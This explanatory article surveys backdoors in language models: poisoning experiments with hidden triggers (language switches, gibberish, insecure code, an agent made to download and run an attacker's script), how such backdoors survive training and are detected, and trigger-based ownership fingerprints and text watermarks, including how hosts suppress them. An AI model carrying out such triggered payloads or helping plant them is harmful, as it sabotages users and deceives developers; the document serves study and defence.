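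Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts without the name, the second copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael.

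The German habit can pass through lists of numbers because both copies started with identical parameters. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link the habit to either. The clean lists include the task without the name or the habit, which makes the name the better predictor. The researchers found the same pattern without a German-speaking teacher, in models that took on a nineteenth-century manner after training on archaic bird names. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. The result also means that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

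### What survives further training

Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from close to 100 per cent. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases to compare and found no clear rule for this effect. In another run, clean training quickly stopped the model from reacting to strings that resembled the trigger, while the response to the real trigger lasted longer. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor while also making it less likely to go off by accident.

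Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and the full set cut Pythia's to almost nothing. Using this defence requires knowing that the payload is German, though not what the trigger is.

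Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and this behaviour survived fine-tuning that was not aimed at it. They also tried to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. That behaviour did not survive, although the trigger often made those models produce incoherent text. Planted preferences also fade. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the largest models kept less than 15 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning. Gibberish may last because ordinary fine-tuning never shows the model a sensible reply after the trigger, whereas safety training directly trains it to refuse harmful requests.

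Two groups of developers have put harmless language-switching backdoors into publicly released models so that others can study them. The trillions of training tokens for *Gaperon* (2025), a French–English suite, included 25,600 poisoned samples for a switch to French and as many for German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 99 per cent for these triggers. It also cites evidence that they redirect parts of the model that already handle French and German, which may explain why this payload is fairly easy to teach. The training data for *Apertus* (2025) included only 50 poisoned conversations, each twice, and Antoun and colleagues found no reliable response to that trigger in preliminary tests. A hundred exposures were too few here as well, though later fine-tuning may also have weakened the effect.

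A more demanding payload can need far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a software agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, including 2,500 poisoned documents, and then used clean data to train it as an agent. When the trigger was a rare string, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4 per cent of test prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was about 10 per cent, and it rose to 93 per cent when the trigger was instead a particular kind of file path in the user's request.

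Ten times the 250 documents thus had very little effect. The comparison with Souly and colleagues isn't clean, because Hu and colleagues changed the payload and also tested after extensive further training. Still, the result shows that the 250 figure doesn't necessarily hold for a harmful action in a finished product. Nobody has shown that it holds for insecure code tailored to each program either, and Hu and colleagues leave that question open. Their attack success rates rose with model size, so larger models are not necessarily safer.

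### A trigger as a no-entry sign

Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could also use gibberish to protect their pages from chatbots. Many chatbots retrieve web pages and read them before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A publisher that objects could put the trigger on its pages, and a model with the backdoor would then produce gibberish whenever it retrieved one.

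The low poison count makes the idea more practical than it first appears, since a large publisher has far more than 250 pages of its own. The backdoor would also affect only models whose developers had collected the poisoned text. But that means it offers no protection against models that already exist, or against developers who filter the text out. Zhang and colleagues think perplexity filters might catch gibberish. A publisher that successfully keeps crawlers off its site also keeps its poison out of the training data.

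The protected pages could also undo the backdoor. If a crawler collects an article with the trigger at the top, the next model learns from an example in which sensible text follows the trigger. The publisher could avoid this by putting the trigger at the end. Hiding the trigger from the host is harder, because the same string must appear on every protected page in a form that software can read. Once the host notices the string, it can easily delete it from retrieved pages.

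In the meantime, the scheme harms users, who get nonsense in answer to their questions. Other people could also copy the publisher's trigger and use it for sabotage, by pasting it into a rival's website or an email that an assistant is going to summarise. There is no direct evidence that the scheme works, since Zhang and colleagues put the trigger after short instructions and did not test long retrieved articles. It might cause a developer some trouble for a while as a protest, but it seems a worse way to control access than a login page, which keeps out the software without breaking anything for others.

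### Errors that look ordinary

Backdoors that subtly degrade output are older than those that produce gibberish. Wallace and colleagues poisoned a translation system so that it translated the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". The English sentences read naturally, and accuracy on ordinary test text did not noticeably drop.

A chat model can also generate false evidence for a false answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one to produce the false claim that California is larger than Texas. When asked about it, the model gave the wrong area for both states, making California slightly larger. This attack had no trigger, but the reply looks just like the mistakes chatbots make without poisoning.

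Insecure code may do more damage. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer building a website who asks a model to complete a function that displays a page. A clean model suggests a standard command that makes users' input safe to display. The poisoned model suggests a similar command that skips this protection, which lets an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers. Both versions are valid code, suit the context and display the page, so a casual reader would miss the difference. The researchers' scanner, which looks for specific kinds of vulnerability, detects most such models.

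Clean models make mistakes too, so an investigator can't easily tell whether a wrong answer comes from a backdoor. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly without the trigger and 80 per cent with it. A wrong answer is then only twice as likely when the backdoor is active, so a single mistake is weak evidence. Gibberish can be much stronger evidence. If a clean model produces it once in 10,000 replies and a triggered one does so almost every time, a gibberish reply is nearly 10,000 times as likely when the backdoor is active.

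Some subtle payloads are easier to confirm than others. If a system always turns iced coffee into hot coffee, anyone who becomes suspicious can test that phrase and reproduce the error. Errors scattered at random across many questions leave no such pattern, so a tester can detect them only by averaging results over many questions. Random errors are also less useful to an attacker, who cannot predict which answers will be wrong. By contrast, an attacker whose payload produces insecure code may need only one programmer to accept one suggestion.

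### How many questions it takes

How large a sample would show the drop from 90 to 80 per cent? Suppose a tester asks n questions with the trigger and n without it. The tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, in a two-sided test that would notice a change in either direction, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The standard approximation is

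n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and n ≈ 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. The tester needs about 200 questions in each condition, or 400 answers in all. Asking the same questions both ways can reduce this somewhat, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

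The number of questions needed to detect a drop in accuracy grows quickly as the drop gets smaller. Telling 90 per cent from 88 per cent takes about 3,800 questions per condition, while ten would be plenty to detect gibberish.

A computer can easily run and mark two hundred questions in an afternoon if someone knows the right answers. For code, a right answer must also be secure, so each one may need a security review. The calculation also assumes that the tester already has the trigger. A tester without it can't include it in either set of questions, so the model scores 90 per cent on both, however many questions the tester asks.

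If a tester tried 1,000 suspected triggers at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test would flag about 50 harmless ones by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the whole list to about 5 per cent requires a much stricter threshold for each candidate, which raises the number of questions to about 600 per candidate, or 600,000 altogether. Even then, the tester would not find the real trigger if it was not on the list.

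## Fixed secret replies as proof of ownership

Secret triggers make sabotage hard to detect, but they can also help owners recognise copies of their models. Suppose the capitals model answers "hedgehog" to an unusual string of characters that only its owner knows. If a stranger's chatbot gives the same answer to that string, it is probably the same model or one derived from it.

The owner usually can't compare the two models' parameters, because a suspected host keeps those private and offers only an API, an interface that accepts questions and returns answers. Even when the owner can see the parameters, they are a poor guide. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far the parameters of 14 other models were from those of Meta's LLaMA2 7B. Three unrelated models had average distances between 115 and 145. Most of the 11 models derived from LLaMA2 were much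 closer, but one was at 189, further than any of the unrelated models.

### From pictures to language models

Ownership backdoors began with image classifiers. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned a random class to each of 100 abstract pictures (one was labelled "automobile") and trained classifiers on them along with ordinary photographs. These classifiers gave the assigned class for all 100. Classifiers trained without the abstract pictures matched 7 per cent of the assignments with ten classes and 1 per cent with a hundred, about the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than half a percentage point.

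Matching answers prove little if the claimant could have chosen the pictures afterwards, because anyone can show 100 abstract pictures to somebody else's classifier, write down its answers and present the list as a secret mark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the pictures and labels before any dispute. The commitment hides the pictures and labels from other people and prevents the owner from changing them later. To prove ownership, the owner reveals them, and a judge checks that they match the commitment and that the suspected model gives the listed labels.

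Adi and colleagues called their method watermarking. Many later papers use that term only for marks in generated text, and call a mark in the model itself a fingerprint.

Language models brought a new difficulty, because the people who download them often train them further (fine-tuning), which can erase a backdoor. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, worked with models such as BERT, which developers fine-tune for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. They put the backdoor in the numbers that represent the trigger word, because later training changes those relatively little. Some triggers were rare words, and others were combinations of common words that hardly ever occur together, such as "green idea nose", which a filter is less likely to catch.

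The marked model should classify any review containing the trigger as positive. The owner tests this on negative reviews, since an accurate unmarked model would seldom classify those as positive. Without fine-tuning after marking, the backdoor worked more than 99.7 per cent of the time on all five test datasets. Gu and colleagues also report high success rates after fine-tuning.

### Ten secret questions

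A chatbot can reply with any text, so a secret reply can be far less likely to occur by chance than one label out of two or ten. *Instructional Fingerprinting* shows how an owner might use this. The owner first writes ten secret queries, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The correct reply to all ten is the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, mixed with about five ordinary instructions per pair to keep the model from producing nonsense, and publishes it. The fine-tuning takes less than a minute for a 13-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the ten queries and counts how many times it gives the secret reply.

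The researchers marked 11 models, then simulated what someone copying them might do by fine-tuning each one on ordinary instructions or conversations. One version of their method recovered every reply from every model, but it needs a private add-on and some of the suspect model's parameters, so it can't be used when a host offers only an API. The version that works through an API did much worse at first, with 32 to 78 per cent of the replies surviving, depending on the model.

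Putting the secret string inside something like a normal chat exchange helped a lot. In tests on four models and three datasets, every reply survived in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 75 per cent survived in the other. But in two of the 12, the marked model also gave the secret reply to a fifth or a third of the queries that only resembled the secret ones, so a curious host is more likely to find it by chance.

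### What owners want from a fingerprint

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists five requirements that designers usually set for a fingerprint. It should be harmless, meaning that it doesn't make the model worse at its job. It should be effective, appearing when the owner asks for it, and reliable, not appearing in unrelated models. It should be robust enough to survive changes such as fine-tuning, compression or a host's standing instructions about how to answer. It should also be stealthy, so that the host can't easily pick the owner's test queries out of ordinary traffic.

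An attacker wants most of these properties too. Effectiveness is the attack success rate, and harmlessness is performance on clean inputs. Reliability is the main exception. It doesn't matter to a saboteur if an unrelated model happens to produce the same insult, but an owner who relied on such a coincidence would accuse an innocent company of theft.

### Counting coincidences

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) made the chance of a coincidence easier to calculate by having a hash function, rather than the owner, choose the replies. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The owner prepares ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt", and the function picks a reply to each question. Its input is the question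 together with both complete lists, so changing one question changes the replies to all of them.

The owner trains the model to give these replies. In a dispute, the owner hands over the two lists and names the hash function. A judge works out which reply belongs to which question, asks the suspected model all ten questions and counts how many answers begin with the right words.

Suppose an unrelated model matches each reply with probability 1/256. The probability of exactly k matches in ten queries is

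P(k) = C(10, k) × (1/256)ᵏ × (255/256)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. For three matches, C(10, 3) is 120, and the formula gives 120 × (1/16,777,216) × 0.973, or 6.96 in a million. Four or more matches add only about 0.05 in a million, so the chance of three or more is about 7 in a million. An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated models would have less than a 1 per cent chance of falsely accusing any of them.

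This calculation assumes that the matches are independent, so that one coincidence doesn't make another more likely. The hedgehog scheme doesn't satisfy that assumption, because all ten queries share a reply. A model that happened to answer one jumble of Chinese and Japanese with that word would probably answer the others the same way. In the extreme case, where a model matches either all ten or none, the chance of three or more matches is 1 in 256, over 500 times the calculated chance.

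Chain & Hash comes much closer to independence because the hash function picks each reply separately. A model that began every answer with "Sure" would match only the questions assigned that reply. The owner must still fix the questions in advance, because someone who could keep trying new lists of questions until one matched could falsely claim to own almost any model.

Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten. With a 1 in 256 chance of a match per question, the false-positive rate would be about 7 in 10,000. They point out that the true chance can be much lower, because a chatbot may begin its answer with any token, not just one of the 256 replies. In their tests, unmarked models matched less than once in 1,000 tries. At 1 in 1,000 per question, they calculate a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000.

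The threshold matters most when fine-tuning has damaged the fingerprint. A model that still gave each reply 90 per cent of the time would pass either test almost every time. At 40 per cent, the rate to which several models fell in *Instructional Fingerprinting* before the researchers improved the queries, the owner would get at least two matches 95 per cent of the time and at least three 83 per cent of the time. An owner who required all ten matches, the usual standard in that paper, would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts.

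### Odd replies and natural ones

As with gibberish, a reply is stronger evidence of ownership the less often unmarked models give it. But a reply that no other model would give tends to look strange. A host who finds "hedgehog" in the logs after a line of garbled Chinese will wonder who sent the query, and can block similar ones. An ordinary question with the expected answer, such as "Lima" for the capital of Peru, would attract no attention, but it wouldn't prove ownership because any decent model would give the same answer.

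Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, looked for a compromise. Their queries are ordinary English. For each one, they rank the possible first tokens of the answer by the probability that the unmarked model gives them. They skip the most likely tokens, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and choose at random among the next three. The resulting replies are "sensible, but uncommon", with an average probability of 1.4 per cent under the unmarked model. Training the model to give replies it might have produced anyway also distorts its behaviour less than teaching it completely random answers to ordinary questions.

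The evidence from each pair is weaker, though. Another capable model might well rank the same tokens in a similar order, and the random choice among three guarantees only that a match has at most a 1 in 3 chance. At 1 in 3, ten matches out of ten would occur by chance about 17 times in a million. Ten natural replies out of ten could therefore be weaker evidence than three odd ones out of ten. If the chance were 1.4 per cent for every reply, three or more matches out of ten would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

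An owner can make up for this with more pairs. If the model contains M pairs, the owner chooses each reply from k candidates and claims the model when more than m replies match, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues show that

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3 and a threshold of half the replies, the limit is 57 per cent for ten pairs, which is too high to be useful, but it falls to 0.4 per cent for a hundred pairs and less than 1 in 10²⁴ for a thousand. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and report no loss of usefulness. They say this is about a hundred times as many pairs as earlier methods allowed.

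A second conflict is between stealth and robustness. *CTCC* (2025) argues that fingerprints based on rare tokens survive tampering quite well, but software can detect the queries by their high perplexity. The plain questions in Chain & Hash are harder to detect, but fine-tuning the model or merging it with another erases their replies more easily.

*CTCC* spreads the trigger over two turns of a conversation. In its example, the user first claims not to like drinking water and later mentions having drunk three bottles of it that day. The contradiction sets off a preset reply, although neither message looks odd by itself. When the researchers applied the heavier of two levels of disturbance to the input text, the success rate on LLaMA2 fell to 80 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for *Instructional Fingerprinting* and 68 per cent for Chain & Hash. But real users also contradict themselves,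 so some of them would presumably receive the secret reply.

### Showing the secret uses it up

An owner who uses a secret to prove ownership has to reveal it. Adi and colleagues noted in 2018 that an opponent who knows the secret pictures can retrain the classifier to give them different labels. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen in court. The owner shows at least one query and its reply to everyone involved, including the thief. The thief can then share the pair with others who run copies of the same model. If they train their copies to forget it, the owner's next lawsuit may fail.

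The simplest solution is to have many pairs. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a pair becomes public and useless after a single test. At ten pairs per dispute, 24,576 pairs would last for more than 2,400 disputes.

A large supply of pairs also lets an owner put different ones into each licensed copy. In 2024 an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b. Nasery, Contente and colleagues recount that it turned out to be a proprietary model its owner had shared privately for early access. Separate fingerprints might have shown whose copy had leaked. But they could fail if several recipients compared their copies, and Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give guarding against this as another reason to use many pairs.

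*CTCC* uses a general rule instead of a fixed list of queries, so the owner can write new contradictory conversations after some have become public. This only partly solves the problem, because the preset reply stays the same and a host who has seen it once can watch for it in the model's answers.

Adi and colleagues sketch a more elaborate method, in which the owner convinces a verifier that the hidden pictures produce the hidden labels without revealing either. It works if the verifier has a copy of the model. It would not help much against a host that offers the model only through an API, since the host sees every query.

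*iSeal* keeps part of the secret outside the model. A registration authority draws a secret key and uses it to set up an encoder, a separate neural network that scrambles text. The owner trains the language model to unscramble the text. In a dispute, a judge picks a sentence from the authority's list, scrambles it and sends it to the suspected model. If the answer is similar enough to the original sentence, the judge concludes that the model is a copy.

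The judge uses a different sentence for the next case, so a thief who saw the first exchange has learned little. Changing a few words of the answer doesn't help the thief much, because the judge measures similarity with BLEU, a score researchers use for translations, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the changes.

Xiong and colleagues report that this method succeeded every time on 12 models, against more than ten kinds of attack, while earlier fingerprints failed when the thief unlearned them or altered the replies. The method requires an authority and a judge whom all sides trust, because the authority and the judge both have access to the encoder. Scrambled text probably doesn't look much like a user's question, so a cautious host might refuse to answer it.

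### Hosts that try to hide a copy

Many robustness tests assume that the host fine-tunes its copy for ordinary business reasons. Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied a host that is trying to avoid detection. It has the model's parameters and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but it doesn't know the secret pairs. It also has no other model of the same quality, so it must hide the fingerprint while still giving users good answers from the copy.

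The researchers tested ten published schemes and measured the share of the owner's queries that no longer produced a valid reply. The share was between 94 and 100 per cent for the nine schemes whose fingerprints consist of fixed replies or unusual queries. These nine include *Instructional Fingerprinting*, Chain & Hash and the scalable scheme, which some of the researchers had designed. In most cases the model kept at least 90 per cent of its performance on standard benchmarks.

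These figures come from the most successful tests, and some combinations of model and checking method held up better. One scheme teaches the model invented facts about novels that don't exist. When the owner could ask each question in four ways and accept the right name anywhere in any answer, about 70 per cent of the fingerprints failed on a Llama model, while close to 95 per cent still failed on a Qwen model.

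An owner can still have some evidence when 95 per cent of queries fail. Nasery, Contente and colleagues measured this failure rate for Chain & Hash in a test with 128 pairs, accepting the reply anywhere in the answer. The remaining 5 per cent would be about six matches. An unrelated model with a 1 in 256 chance of matching each question would average half a match, and would reach six or more only about 13 times in a million. That figure is too low, because a common word can easily appear somewhere in an answer by accident. Still, the comparison suggests that having many pairs gives some protection against a host that suppresses most of them, though more pairs do not help if every query fails.

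These failures are hard to prevent. A model that has memorised a reply is unusually confident of it, so the reply is easy to spot for a host who can inspect the model's probabilities. Training the model less thoroughly would reduce that confidence, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase the fingerprint more easily. Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend queries that look like those of real users, replies that don't stand out in the probabilities and checks that don't depend on exact recall. They also recommend making fingerprints independent, so that finding one doesn't help the host find the rest. The tenth scheme, a statistical watermark that certain topics switch on, did better, though 65 per cent of its queries failed.

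### Designs from 2026

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (October 2026) repeats two of these criticisms: strange pairs are easy to notice, and exact matching is fragile. Its own approach is statistical. Other recent designs keep the trigger but replace the fixed reply with something less obvious.

*R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the fingerprint in the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. When the trigger is present, the marked model adds unnecessary checks to its reasoning. Training also rewards the model for keeping the final answer correct. After fine-tuning, the owner could still detect the fingerprint more than 95 per cent of the time.

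The payload, extra checks in the model's reasoning, is better hidden than the trigger, which is the word "copyright" spelled backwards. The owner needs to see the reasoning, which a host can leave out of its answers. Reasoning models often double-check their work without any backdoor, so the owner must also show that the extra checks came from the backdoor.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes an ownership test in which both the questions and the answers look ordinary. The owner asks about a chosen subject, and the model gives fluent, relevant answers. The fingerprint is in how each answer organises its meaning, which the owner's detector compares with private templates. One answer reveals little to anyone without the templates. According to the paper, however, a host who observed many tests might work out part of the pattern, and new uses of the model require new templates.

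An owner can also look for distinctive behaviour that the model already has, which can't harm the model because it involves no changes to it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses the owner's access to the original model to construct suitable queries, and then needs only text answers from the suspect model. Xiong and colleagues object to such methods in general, arguing that other people with access to the model could find similar behaviour and claim ownership.

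Li and colleagues report the clearest figures in their benchmark of beneficial backdoors. In the task where a secret phrase makes the model name its makers, all four models gave the fixed reply to every triggered input and to no others. Each model was trained on only 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples, and for two of them, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough.

However, Li and colleagues put the trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places before the user's message. A host running a stolen copy writes its own system prompt, and the owner may be unable to add anything to it. The benchmark's results are therefore more relevant to an owner who still controls how the model runs than to one trying to catch a thief. Li and colleagues also found that their backdoors often survived further training on general instructions, but that training on code weakened some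 of them.

### A fingerprint that nobody planted

In 2024, an unusual skill exposed a copied model without any planted secret. A team at Stanford had released Llama3-V, a model that handles both images and text. Nasery, Contente and colleagues describe it as derived from the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit. Llama3-V could read a rare ancient script on Chinese bamboo slips, a skill that MiniCPM's developers had taught their model from unpublished scans. After public scrutiny, the Stanford team apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

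This skill had several properties that designers try to build into secret replies. A request to read an old inscription is an ordinary query for a model that handles images, and the correct reading is an ordinary reply. Teaching the skill made the model more useful without reducing its performance. Natural replies are usually less convincing as proof, but a correct reading was strong evidence because hardly any other model could have produced one.

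An owner can't easily plan for such a case. The skill identifies a model only until other models acquire it, which may happen as soon as somebody publishes similar training data. A shared skill could also mean that a rival obtained the owner's data and trained its own model on it. That might be a serious grievance, but it is different from copying the model.

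## Statistical watermarks that a trigger switches on

A fixed secret reply gives an owner one piece of evidence per question, and a determined host can often suppress it. The toy model's covert tag instead spreads the evidence over many small word choices. None of them looks odd, and the owner can lose some and still have enough evidence. Text watermarks work the same way, but they normally mark everything a model writes. Researchers have since trained models that add the watermark only when a trigger is present.

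### Green and red tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known text watermark, the red-green scheme. Before the model picks each token, the watermarking software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The same key and previous token always give the same split, but the split changes with the previous token, so "large" might be green after "very" and red after "a". The split looks random to anyone without the key.

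In the simplest version, the model can use only green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who doesn't know the lists has a 1 in 65,536 chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row. But this version fails when only one token fits and that token is red. For example, if "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model can't write the former president's name.

The practical version favours green tokens without banning red ones. A model first computes a score for every token, called a logit. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before this step. If the green tokens had a total probability of g without the watermark, their new total is

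g·e^δ / (g·e^δ + 1 − g)

Suppose δ is 2, and the model would write "big" 60 per cent of the time and "large" 40 per cent. If only "large" is green, its probability rises to 83 per cent, and either word reads well. Now suppose the model gives "Lima", which is red, a probability of 99.9 per cent, while all the alternatives are green. The chance of a wrong token rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. The watermark therefore weakens as one token becomes much more likely than the rest.

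Some text leaves almost no choice about what to write next, so it has no room for a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the examples of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard line of computer code, which a person and a model would write the same way.

### Counting green tokens

The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the split at each position in a text and count the green tokens. Let G be that count, T the length of the text in tokens and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The test statistic is

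z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so z measures how many standard deviations the count is above its expected value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens has a green share of 40 per cent, 15 points above the expected 25, and its z of 30/6.1, or about 4.9, easily passes a threshold of 4. If the mark is faint and the green share is only 28 per cent, T must be (4 × 0.433/0.03)², or about 3,300 tokens, to reach z = 4, where 0.433 is √(0.25 × 0.75). That is roughly 2,500 English words, and 25 times as much text as a 15-point excess needs to reach the same z.

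A strong watermark can be detected even in a short text. In the paper's opening example, 28 of 36 tokens are green when 9 would be expected, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. They use a normal approximation, which is unreliable so far from the average in such a short text. The exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly a thousand times higher but still negligible.

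They also tested about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, and detected 98.4 per cent of them. The passages had 159.5 green tokens on average, or 80 per cent. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026), a paper on how strong to make the mark, estimates the green share by assuming that g is always close to γ, and reports that the estimate closely matches the share measured in several models. Here the estimate would be 88 per cent, which is too high, presumably because some tokens were nearly certain whatever their colour. Most of the missed passages gave the model few choices of token, and were typically text it had memorised.

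Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times has thirty green tokens from that pair alone. Counting each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once fixes this.

The mark also tolerates editing. Each split depends only on the token before it, so changing one token affects at most two counts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that, in the simplest version, a 1,000-token text would still have z = 6.3 even if someone who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way.

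### Text watermarks in use

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with a method called SynthID, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, and *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that it is based on Google's published design. Like the red-green scheme, SynthID combines a key with the recent text to decide which words to favour, though the two differ in detail.

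Anthropic was responding to the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Claude's mark applies worldwide. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that other signatories of the same code of practice will introduce their own marks.

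Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that Anthropic acknowledges its mark may fail on short or factual passages. The "Lima" example shows why. Critics objected that favouring some words must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens after talking to the major providers.

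Readers may not be able to check for the mark themselves. Anthropic had not yet published detection tools when it announced the mark, according to *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026). The mark can also appear in human writing that Claude has edited, so finding it doesn't prove that Claude wrote the original.

### Marking a text and marking a model

All these deployed watermarks help someone find out where a text came from. An ordinary watermark usually doesn't help an owner find out whether a host is running a stolen model. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, so a host who copies the model's parameters and runs them with other software gets unmarked text.

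A triggered tag has to be in the model's parameters. It is also harder for the host to study than an ordinary watermark, which can be worked out from any of the model's output. A triggered tag marks only selected answers, so the host first has to learn which ones contain it.

| | Ordinary text watermark | Triggered tag |
|---|---|---|
| What it marks | All output | Output produced when the trigger is present |
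| What it identifies | A text | A model |
| Secrets | The key | The key and the trigger |
| Where it is | Usually in the software that picks tokens | In the model's parameters |
| Evidence available | Whatever text someone submits | As many answers as the owner can request |

The last difference matters most in practice. An owner testing a chatbot can keep asking questions, and would reach 3,300 tokens after 17 answers of 200 tokens each. A green share of 28 per cent would be useless to a teacher checking a 500-word essay, because the teacher can't get more text.

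### Training the watermark into the parameters

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn to favour green tokens by itself, without watermarking software. They used two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model. They ran one copy, the teacher, with the software and trained the other, the student, to imitate the teacher.

In their first method, both copies read the same ordinary text. At each position t, let qₜ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token after the software has boosted the green ones, and pₜ the student's probabilities with no software. Training adjusts the student to minimise

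Σₜ KL(qₜ, pₜ), where KL(q, p) = Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

and v runs over the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The training text doesn't need a watermark, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not from the words that come next.

In the second method, the teacher generates 640,000 watermarked passages and the student trains on them in the usual way. This method needs only the teacher's text, so an outsider could use it to imitate somebody else's watermark.

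The researchers then had each model write 5,000 news article continuations of 200 tokens each. For each continuation, they computed a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. They also varied how many previous tokens determined the split. The table gives median p-values for δ = 2 and γ = 0.25.

| Previous tokens that determine the split | Teacher with software | Student, first method | Student, second method |
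|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The software applies all three equally well, but the student doesn't, probably because it has to memorise the green lists. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first row requires one list, the second 50,000 and the third 2.5 billion. More training helps. In the two-token case, training five times as long lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. A single fixed list is the easiest to learn, but it should also be the easiest for an outsider to work out.

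A mark in the parameters survives changes to the host's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lower temperatures strengthened the mark. But marked text was less fluent and had higher average perplexity under a larger model. The unmarked student's text scored 11.8. When the mark depended on one previous token, the teacher with its software scored 16.5, and the two marked students scored 17.6 and 19.2.

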